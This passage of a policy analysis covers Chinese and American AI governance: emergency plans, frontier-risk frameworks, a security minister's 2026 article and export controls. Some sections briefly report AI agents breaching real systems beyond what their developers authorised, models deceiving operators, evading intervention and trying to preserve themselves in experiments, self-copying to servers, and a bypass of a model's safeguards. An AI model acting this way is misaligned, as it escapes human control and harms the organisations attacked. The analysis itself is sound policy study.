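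The plan doesn't include AI in its definition of emergencies or make any agency responsible for it. It divides emergencies into natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to social order. Cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents count as accidents, and the CAC, under its Party name, coordinates the response to them. The police ministry handles threats to social order, the National Health Commission handles medical emergencies, and the Ministry of Emergency Management handles industrial accidents and natural disasters.

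Which agency responds would depend on the kind of damage. If a model wrote a computer worm, the CAC would coordinate the response. If a model helped someone cause an epidemic, the health commission would probably be in charge, and it might take some time to discover that AI had played a part. The CAC would also be the most natural agency to handle a model that had copied itself onto other servers without yet harming anyone, though rules about network accidents are an odd fit for a model acting on its own.

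The general procedures would still apply. The company involved must act at once to contain the incident and report truthfully to the local Party committee or government, and officials may not delay, falsify or conceal reports. The province usually takes command of a major incident first, and the centre can take over. Officials should also raise the level of response decisively for extreme events that are improbable, high-risk and out of the ordinary, an instruction that comes closer to covering a loss of control than the entry on AI safety does.

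When the central authorities respond, a national command body or the Party's propaganda department decides with the lead agency what to tell the public. In most cases the authorities should hold a press conference within 24 hours, but they should also "guide" public opinion. None of these arrangements covers notifying other countries, so a foreign government could not rely on them for a quick warning.

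In September 2025, TC260 also issued a guide advising companies on generative AI incidents. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as content breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, and ranks them partly by the importance of the service and the size of the business losses. The guide covers four phases, from preparation to recovery, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It is the most practical Chinese text on AI emergencies, but because it is guidance for service providers, it does little about open-weight models.

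In 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. CNCERT, the network emergency centre, warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that attackers could take it over. A state-backed industry alliance then told organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down if they saw any. The incident was small by the standards of frontier risk, but regulators were responding to a system that might act against its user's wishes, and they did not wait for a new law.

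### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Much of China's work on frontier risks happens outside the regulator, in member institutions of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders had a diplomatic reason for creating it. In 2024 the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, and according to Sheehan, foreign contacts told China that it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who cared about safety then used this to press the government.

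DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) likewise presents the association as a way to gain a place in AI safety discussions. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls it a "research network".

Sheehan heard that the association comes under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which also coordinates AI policy among the ministries. The association is not formally part of the government, and Sheehan finds it unclear whether it has any power beyond that of its members, who include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the government research institute CAICT. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes its creation as a pivotal moment for governing frontier AI in China, but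 also describes substantial challenges at home. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly describes obstacles to the association turning its ambition into real influence.

The association's members do the testing. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of government-linked institutions by the American think tank IAPS, found several that already did work similar to that of the British and American institutes. Most of the association's members were among the organisations it described. Zhang and colleagues give two examples. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of fifteen coding models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often an untrained person could get complete attack code from a model. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated frontier risks using methods it shares with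 American and British evaluators.

CAICT's question about untrained people is the right one for frontier risk because it concerns uplift, which the content test does not measure. But CAICT published its result in a report, and nobody had to withdraw a model because of it.

### Yellow lines and red lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It comes closer than any official Chinese text to specifying when a developer should stop. Its thresholds are yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, which mark unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before continuing. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release.

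The thresholds cover cyberattack, biological threats and loss of control. One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". To check a model against the thresholds, the developer would first predict its abilities from its size and training, then test it before release and monitor it afterwards. For biology, the two organisations recommend testing with question sets such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench.

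Exam questions are easy to administer and repeat, but they test only a model's knowledge, while a red line about lowered barriers concerns what a person can do with the model's help. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without the model. A developer whose model scores well below any worrying level could therefore still be unsure whether it crosses the red line, and a developer whose model scores above that level could argue that textbooks contain the same facts.

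Adopting the framework is also voluntary. The two organisations wrote it as an example for companies to follow, and neither can stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from releasing a model. In the example of the open-weight model with biological knowledge, a company following the framework would test the model before publishing it and might withhold the weights. But the company would have to choose to do this while its competitors went on publishing.

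### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

These three companies know the official tests well. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the national standard, and Zhipu helped draft TC260-003. They have published much less on frontier risks. In its November 2025 indicators, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found no public safety framework at any of the three. In such a framework, a developer commits to tests for dangerous capabilities, to thresholds, and to what it will do when a model reaches one.

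Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework that sets thresholds for severe risk, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep the risk below those thresholds. Zhang and colleagues found that none of the three companies had published one. They add that this failure isn't specific to China, since eight of the twenty signatories overall had broken the same promise.

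Alibaba, DeepSeek and fifteen other Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess a model's safety before making it public and to keep testing it afterwards. A July 2025 revision added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed. The wording is loose enough that a company could keep the promise with the content test it already runs.

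DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the results, so a lack of published results doesn't prove that a company hasn't tested. But secret tests can't reassure anyone outside the company, and a foreign government can't tell a careful developer from one that has done nothing. Concordia AI surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published risk evaluations. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues compared more than forty American and Chinese policy documents and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge tests for dangerous capabilities but have not adopted them systematically.

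This does not necessarily mean that American companies are safe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Because the promise was published, everyone could see the change, and critics could quote the old text against the new one. They cannot do this with the three Chinese companies, which have no comparable published text.

### Can regulators turn the content system to frontier risks?

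One explanation for this record is that content control takes staff and attention away from frontier safety. Companies have few compliance staff, who spend their time on keywords, question banks and monthly updates. Regulators have also hired and trained people for content control. Zhang and colleagues cite two reviews that support part of this argument, that content control takes priority. Zou and colleagues found that content safety is common to China's binding AI rules, and the Asia Society found that the government implicitly ranks control of information above other AI risks.

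Neither review shows that the work on content caused the neglect of frontier risks. Many companies outside China have no content test to pass and have published no safety framework either. The content regulator has also begun to take frontier risks seriously. Sheehan reports that TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, WG9, which he expects to become a central place for understanding and handling such risks. If content had crowded out everything else, this work would probably have started in another part of the state.

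Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that China could build on its existing system. Regulators already require an assessment before launch, ongoing monitoring and a quick response to problems. The researchers recommend that regulators add evaluations of catastrophic risk and require frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. They see the numerical pass marks in the national standard as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards.

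Their argument fits the administrative side well. China has a regulator that can keep a public chatbot off the market, a stronger power than the publication duties Zhang and colleagues describe in California and New York. China can also act quickly. The Interim Measures took effect nine months after ChatGPT came out, and TC260 had a detailed test ready about six months after that. A similar effort on cyberattack skills, where CAICT already has a method, could plausibly produce a first test within a year.

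The technical side is harder. Calling the present standard "capability-based" overstates it, because its pass marks measure how a model responds to questions. A model can have dangerous knowledge and still refuse 95 percent of the time. Regulators would need a separate limit for each dangerous capability instead of an overall average. They would also need assessors who understand biology or computer security, since keyword lists can't identify a working laboratory protocol. They might also want outside assessors, since TC260-003 lets providers assess themselves, with responsible managers signing the report.

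Coverage is a bigger obstacle. For a chatbot that runs on the company's servers, regulators could add a frontier test to the content test at registration. For models that companies use only internally, they would first need rules that apply before a model is offered to the public. For open-weight models, they would have to test what a model can do after someone has removed its refusals, and be ready to forbid publication. That would burden DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai far more than adding 50 questions to the question bank.

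The crowding-out view therefore explains the past better than it predicts the future. Officials built the system for the risk they cared about most, and they could adapt it quickly for public services that a company controls, where the new risk resembles the old one. For open weights and internal use, the delay would come mainly from the economic cost, which experience with content tests does not reduce.

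Other governments have little to gain from the current content test, since they do not want to know how a model answers questions about heroic martyrs. They would have more to gain from a test for attack code or pathogens. Chinese regulators could adopt a foreign method for such a test, or offer their own, without changing the political part of the assessment.

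## The state security minister's article of September 2026

On 13 September 2026 the magazine *China Cyberspace* posted an article on AI by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of Beijing's most detailed warnings yet about the technology. Cyberattack is the frontier risk that Chen describes most concretely, and a test for it would also be the easiest for Chinese regulators to add to their existing system.

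The CAC runs the magazine, so Chen was writing for the officials who regulate China's internet. His article appeared the day before TC260 released version 3.0 of its Framework, and eleven days before Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington. Chen had earlier marked the tenth anniversary of Xi's doctrine with *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, which called for more technological self-reliance and better defences against foreign sanctions.

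### What Chen takes from Xi

Chen begins with Xi's instructions, then describes the dangers of AI, and ends with what officials should do. In the opening, which Caixin reprinted, he calls AI the main battlefield of global technological competition and a new field of rivalry between great powers. He then draws eight points of guidance from Xi's statements.

In Cowhig's translation, the first point on the list, on national strategy, is that officials must treat AI as a strategic industry and include it in the country's overall development plans. The second, on development policy, is that they should mobilise resources nationwide, rely on China's own technology and concentrate on practical applications. The third, on values, is that AI should serve "the well-being of all humanity" and help with problems such as education and healthcare.

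In this passage, Chen presents humanity as benefiting from AI, much as the Global AI Governance Initiative does, but he does not present it as endangered by AI. He starts from a programme that Xi has already decided on and treats the risks as obstacles to it, so it would be odd for him to conclude that China should slow down.

### The six risks

*中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), on the Chinese finance portal JRJ, reproduces the six risks at length. According to Chen, AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June 2026, and their models handled over 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day.

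| Risk | Threat | Who or what causes it | What is in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts that spread rumours cheaply and in bulk | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Party rule, the political system, official ideology |
| Cyberattack | Models that find flaws in bulk and carry out complex attacks | Some countries and organisations | Critical information infrastructure |
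| Espionage and leaks | AI tools that collect and analyse data; sensitive material typed into foreign products; insecure agents | Foreign intelligence services, careless users, software defects | State data, trade secrets, personal information |
| Technological monopoly | Blacklists of companies, export controls, control of standards, closed-source products | "Relevant countries", meaning chiefly the United States | Innovation in the countries under restriction, global supply chains |
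| Social governance | Opaque algorithms, poisoned data, misuse of personal data, automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible | The systems, the people who build and use them, and outdated law | Public trust, public order, the state's ability to regulate |
| Military affairs | AI that improves intelligence, targeting and command | Whichever military masters it | The initiative on the battlefield |

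In four of the six risks, the danger comes mainly from propagandists, hackers, spies and soldiers who use AI against China. In the monopoly risk, the harm comes from governments that keep AI away from China. Chen accuses them of doing this in the name of "safeguarding national security", which is Beijing's usual complaint that other governments overstretch the concept.

Of the risks Chen describes, only the risk to social governance comes largely from AI systems themselves. He worries about decisions that are biased or can't be explained, and about who should answer for them. A system for approving loans could raise these problems. The risk of leaks also has a technical element. Chen says that open-source agents such as "Lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, have structural flaws that let outsiders take over a device or expose its user's data. CNCERT also warned that the agent could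 misunderstand its own user, but Chen doesn't mention this.

Of the three frontier risks, Chen's list includes severe cyberattack but not help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or a system that escapes human control.

Other Chinese officials and advisers discuss loss of control openly, so a taboo can't explain the omission. In July, Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that measures against loss of control need timely improvement as the technology advances. In August, Xue Lan and Chen Ying's *以丰富国际公共产品供给引领人工智能全球治理* (2026), a *People's Daily* article, described AI systems that had deceived their operators, evaded intervention and tried to preserve themselves in experiments. The two scholars said this had happened mostly in simulated tests but that nobody should ignore it. They also warned of unpredictable and serious consequences if a system's goals departed from human intentions and people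 could not intervene in time.

The most likely explanation is that the ministry is a counter-intelligence service, which looks for enemies, and a runaway AI system has no foreign handler. Chen's list is therefore good evidence of what the security service watches for, but not of how the leadership as a whole ranks AI risks.

His list also combines mutual and parallel securitization. The monopoly risk would disappear if Washington dropped its restrictions, but the Party would still worry about political rumours and regulators would still struggle with opaque algorithms. The military risk is mutual in a different way. Chen cites the US-Israeli war with Iran, where he says AI went from a supporting role to a key one, and concludes that the side with better algorithms gains the initiative. This conclusion supports building military AI and gives a negotiator little reason to propose limits on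 it.

### Why cyber capability changed the tone

Chen names two American models in the passage on cybersecurity, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He presents them as signs of a new stage in which finding flaws becomes an industrial process, attack and defence run automatically, and AI fights AI.

A serious intrusion usually takes several steps. The attacker finds one flaw to get in, another to gain more control, and then a route to the target system. Each step used to need skilled people, and failure at any step could stop the attack. Chen says that some countries and organisations can now find flaws quickly and in bulk, link them automatically into a path of attack, and complete complex hacking tasks. This sharply reduces the skill and money needed for an attack.

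This is much more definite than anything in the white paper of May 2025. Cyber capability probably changed the tone by turning a general worry into a threat the ministry already understands. Officials don't need a theory of machine intelligence to understand a tool that can break into a power company's network. They also can't rely on deterring a foreign government if the tool lets smaller groups attack.

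The article followed a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. These events may have made Chen's subject more urgent, but he does not describe them among his six risks. He writes about attackers who direct AI, while the agents in these incidents went beyond what their developers had authorised.

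His examples are also all American. Kimi K3's behaviour in the British sandbox would have complicated a warning about foreign technology.

In Chen's account, a stronger warning about cyberattack is not a case for slowing AI development. If attack and defence both run on AI, a country with weaker models defends itself badly. Guangming Online's *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* (2026) notes that the amended Cybersecurity Law already points in this direction. Chen can therefore treat American progress as a danger and still want Chinese laboratories to move faster.

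### The control system

Chen's first measure is the Party's overall leadership. According to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅* (2026), he wants the Party to control the internet and data, and to turn its leadership into effective governance of AI. Under his second measure, joint action, officials should build AI security into security work in other important fields and set up cross-departmental mechanisms. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) adds that he wants stronger security reviews.

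For early warning, Chen proposes a platform for supervising AI security that would monitor risks and support research on where AI is heading. *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026), in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that he also wants officials to close loopholes promptly and regularly publish guides to risk prevention for companies and government departments.

Much of the rest of the article is industrial policy. Chen calls for research on basic principles, chips, development frameworks and software, and for faster construction of shared data pools and a national computing network. He also wants specific laws on AI research, development, use and oversight, new ways of mobilising the public, and more effective international cooperation.

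These measures are better suited to hostile uses of AI than to accidents. Security reviews can keep a foreign product out of a ministry, and public campaigns can teach employees not to paste confidential documents into a chatbot. Chinese chips would weaken export controls. The laws could matter most for frontier risk, since a law on research and development could cover models that a company uses only in-house. Its effect would depend on what it required the company to do.

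The supervision platform could also detect accidents, because an agent that attacks a network on its own leaves many of the same traces as one that a hacker controls. But investigators who expect a foreign adversary behind every attack may mistake a failed experiment for an operation by another state.

Who runs the platform would also matter, because CNCERT or the CAC could pass technical warnings to companies fairly easily, while an intelligence service would have more reason to protect its sources. Neither Lianhe Zaobao nor China Daily names the responsible agency.

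### The replies to Amodei

On 12 September, the day before Chen's article appeared, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower frontier development. Bloomberg reports that he thought AI capabilities were outpacing safeguards and proposed coordination between companies, the United States and other democracies. Bloomberg found no sign that the two publications were connected, and Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down.

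According to *Mint*, a journalist asked Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun at the time whether China's AI industry threatened the United States. He replied that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make international cooperation on AI regulation harder. *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, called Amodei's proposal to contain China's AI development an "unrealistic delusion".

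*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) puts the two positions side by side, and they look contradictory if the question is whether AI is dangerous. But Mint also describes what Beijing was objecting to. Amodei has argued that democracies should stay ahead of China, supported restrictions on exports of advanced chips, and called for measures to slow China's progress enough to widen the American lead.

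Amodei's position is internally consistent. A country that slows down while ahead gives its rivals time to catch up, so it can be more cautious if they slow down too. Export controls would give American laboratories time to work on safety. Seen from Beijing, the same plan means China gives up its chance to catch up so that American companies can be careful with less risk of losing their lead. The plan also closely matches the monopoly risk described in Chen's article, in which a technological leader uses security to justify holding others back.

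Beijing read Amodei's essay selectively. The news agency ANI listed global cooperation as the last of the essay's three steps. Guo could have welcomed that step while rejecting the export controls, but his quoted answer was about rivalry. He did not deny that advanced AI is dangerous. China was rejecting a slowdown designed to preserve an American lead. It is unknown how China would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally, though the doctrine's emphasis on development suggests that persuading it to accept one would be hard.

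### Does the article help or hinder cooperation?

The article arguably improves the prospects for international agreements on AI. Security services can block agreements that diplomats want, and the head of China's main civilian service has now said publicly that AI makes cyberattacks cheaper and more dangerous. Other officials will find it harder to dismiss these risks as an American exaggeration.

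Scientists from both sides had already reached a similar view. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the researchers who met in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), their joint statement warned that groups with limited technical ability could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and called on countries to work together on prevention. Chen's remark about "organisations" allows for such cooperation, because a criminal group that attacks hospitals in both countries is a problem for both governments.

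Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, interprets the article the opposite way. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, quotes him as saying that Beijing treats AI safety as a contest between adversaries and regards foreign models as a direct threat. He thinks Chen was telling Chinese companies and foreign competitors that China will not compromise data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement.

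Gao is right about the limits. Chen puts Party control first among his measures and counts the flow of sensitive data abroad as a risk. A foreign institute that wanted to test an unreleased Chinese model, or to read the logs of an incident, would be asking for the kind of access that Chen's ministry is supposed to prevent. His closing words on international cooperation do little to change this. China Daily quotes him as opposing "hegemonism and technological barriers", so he too connects cooperation with American restrictions.

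The claim that AI incidents will now become secret is weaker. Political security already came first in the doctrine when TC260 discussed models that deceived their evaluators and CAICT published tests of Chinese coding models. Chen also wants regular public guides to risk. Officials will probably say a fair amount about types of danger but much less about particular failures that embarrass the authorities or expose a weak network.

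If agents under test at an American company escaped and attacked a Chinese electricity supplier, Chen's ministry would see an American model, an automated attack and a critical target, as described in his article's passage on cyberattacks. It would urgently need to know whether Washington had ordered the attack. A quick message explaining that a test had gone wrong, when it began and what was being done to stop it could keep an accident from becoming a confrontation. But a government that had ordered the attack might send the same message, so the ministry would have reason to doubt it unless some technical evidence came with it.

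If Chinese AI agents attacked an American hospital, Beijing would have to admit a failure to a foreign government, and the evidence that made its account believable could include data that the ministry wants to keep in China. Chen's priorities therefore make China more willing to receive warnings than to send them.

An arrangement for cyber emergencies could allow for this by requiring each side to share very little at first, such as the type of target, the time of the attack and whether it has stopped. Each government could provide that without giving the other access to its models or networks. The article makes such an exchange somewhat more likely because it gives the security ministry its own reason to want one. Joint testing and inspection seem no easier to arrange than before, and perhaps harder now that the minister has publicly tied AI security to Party control of data.

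## American and Chinese technology restrictions as a test of mutual securitization

Chen Yixin accuses Washington of using security as an excuse to keep AI technology from China. American officials reply that they have to withhold it because of what China would do with it. If each government's measures depend on the other's behaviour, a concession by one might bring a concession from the other. That dependence describes the measures taken since 2022 fairly well for chips, but much less well for tests of dangerous models.

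### How Washington describes the danger

In October 2024 President Joe Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed federal agencies on AI and national security. He warned that the United States could lose ground to "strategic competitors", a phrase the policy sections use without naming China, and that AI could cause harm through misuse or accidents. Biden wanted above all to protect American national security, but he also wanted to protect human rights, democratic institutions and the rules-based international order.

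Safety was a large part of these orders. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, the government's main contact for AI developers. He gave it 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Testers would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously on their own, or automate the development of similar models. The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber capability.

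These tests cover all three frontier risks, but Biden made them voluntary for companies. China's test is mandatory but does not cover these risks.

Biden also defined safety and security separately, whereas the Chinese word *anquan* covers both, and he included both misuse and accidents in "AI safety". The two still served one national purpose, since he justified testing partly as a way to preserve American leadership in AI.

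Party leaders would have noticed that Biden counted the spread of authoritarianism among the harms AI could do, which made their own political system part of the danger. But he left room for talks by asking the State Department to write a strategy on AI governance within 120 days, including guidance on engaging competitors. The deadline fell in February 2025, after Donald Trump had become president.

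The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, which the commission defined as AI that is as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain. It also wanted multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies, and a priority rating from the Pentagon for their supplies.

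All twelve commissioners approved the report. They wanted to protect the United States and its allies from China, which they believed aims to displace the United States as the leading power. Their recommendation on AGI includes no safety provision, which is strange given that they expected the technology to surpass the sharpest human minds. But the commission can only advise, so its report is better evidence of the mood in Washington than of policy.

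In June 2025, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). CIO Dive quoted him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was referring to limits on American innovators, but Beijing makes much the same complaint about American export controls.

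Testing remained part of the centre's work after it was renamed. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and would also look for malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick's examples did not include models that act maliciously on their own, which Biden had wanted tested.

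Trump's own strategy, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), followed in July. On its opening page, he calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprinted under the same title (2025), describes a race that the United States has to win, as it won the space race. In this account, the main threat to the country is losing that race.

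The plan addresses safety largely through national security testing. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists biosecurity, weaknesses in critical infrastructure and foreign influence among the possible subjects of that testing. The plan also calls for CAISI to study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

This is the closest American counterpart to China's content test, and it checks for some of the same answers that the Chinese test rewards. The White House also wanted federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". But unlike the Chinese test, neither the research task nor the purchasing rule keeps a politically objectionable chatbot from the public.

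The administration aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. China proposed WAICO three days after the plan came out.

Between October 2024 and July 2025, US officials shifted their emphasis from the dangers of AI in general towards the danger of Chinese AI. They continued testing AI models for weapons and cyberattack risks after the change of president, but increasingly described this as national security work instead of safety work.

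### Chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. It argued that China would use the computing power to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out surveillance.

The rules then spread well beyond China. By the autumn of 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about forty countries, and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. In January 2025 the Biden administration had also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that included controls on the trained weights of the most advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

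Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent them by paying to use data centres in other countries over the internet. Some chips may also have reached China physically. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into suspected diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

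The Commerce Department moved to close the gap on 16 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's computing capacity, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

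Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian company. Before November, an exporter could generally sell those chips to the company without a licence because Malaysia was not on the list. Malaysia is now on the list, as are Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rental also exceeds the new limit, and splitting it between two linked data centres would not bring it under the limit, which applies to their combined capacity. If the chips are already installed, the data centre has 90 days to get a licence.

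The Commerce Department promises to decide applications case by case. It also exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops. For everything else, whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters. A Chinese laboratory that wanted 1,000 chips to test a model for dangerous capabilities would need the same licence as one that wanted to build a cyberweapon.

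Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the department as aiming to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power to threaten national security. The arms-embargo list has 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but few besides China have companies likely to rent 750 advanced chips at once, so China is clearly the main target. The rule also burdens American partners. It requires licences to manufacture advanced chips for designers who lack approval, so Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption.

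The department published all this in the week Trump was due to meet Xi, while the Trump administration was divided over chip sales. It may have wanted to show that the controls were not negotiable, or to have more to bargain with. Its justification slightly favors the first explanation, since officials said they were preventing companies from getting around existing limits.

### The June 2026 limits on American models

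On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two AI products built on the same underlying model. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Fable has safeguards for general use, and Anthropic removes some of them in Mythos for a small group of customers.

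The department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign staff in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. A user who bypassed them could use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The department cited as its legal basis a power over emerging technologies and the risk that the models would reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

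Two weeks later, the department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions. On 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable had new safeguards by then. In early July, Mythos was still available only to selected American organisations.

It is unclear how much China had to do with it. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that the letter is not public and that the parties dispute what happened. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said that other companies' models could do the same things. One report, based on a single source, claimed that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

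The limits were a response to a frontier risk, severe cyberattack, but restricting access by nationality is a crude way to control that risk. An American criminal could use the same trick, while a London hospital using the model to find its own security weaknesses would lose access. Export law gave the Commerce Department power over foreigners, so the department restricted foreigners. Still, the measure responded to a specific danger and lasted eighteen days, while the chip controls have lasted four years.

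### What China restricts

China has also put pressure on American chips. In July 2025 Washington agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with American export limits. About two weeks later the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied there were any backdoors, but the press soon reported that officials were urging Chinese companies to avoid the H20.

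China's drive for domestic chips is much older. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, traces it to government guidelines of 2014, followed by a target of making 70 percent of the country's semiconductors at home by 2025. Estimates in 2024 put the actual share at 30 percent and the investment shortfall at a trillion dollars.

In 2026 China moved to keep its own AI in the country. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its two-billion-dollar purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In June the authorities tightened control of overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. They also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. These details come from a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026).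 The newspaper has also reported that China extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies.

The same report describes the more radical idea of limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet released. The Commerce Ministry had held meetings about this with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai over the preceding month. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under national security law, and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. The report relies on three unnamed people, who did not know whether or when the limits would take effect. Two of them said that only future models might be affected.

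In May, a group of Chinese legal experts proposed tiered controls on open-source AI. Developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. The state would bar the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to domestic use. An official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the proposal.

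A company required to keep foreigners from using its model could not publish the weights at all, because weights published on the internet cannot be restricted to Chinese users. The top tier of the experts' proposal could therefore have stopped the release of the open-weight model with biological knowledge, whereas neither the TC260 Framework nor current law prevents it.

But the officials at the meetings seem to have been thinking about losing valuable technology, and a company could satisfy them by offering the same dangerous model as an online service inside China. The limits would reduce frontier risk only if officials sorted models by what they can help people do as well as by how valuable they are.

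### Mobilising society or answering Washington

Scholars disagree about how much China's treatment of AI as a security matter is a response to the United States. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) put domestic causes first. He argued that the central government presents AI this way to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. The framing appealed to the government because of China's long-standing anxieties about falling behind in technology and the regime's concern for its own security, and great-power rivalry reinforced it.

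On this account, provincial governments that might ignore a plan for economic growth will find it harder to ignore one for national security, and the Party would want that effect regardless of what the US government did.

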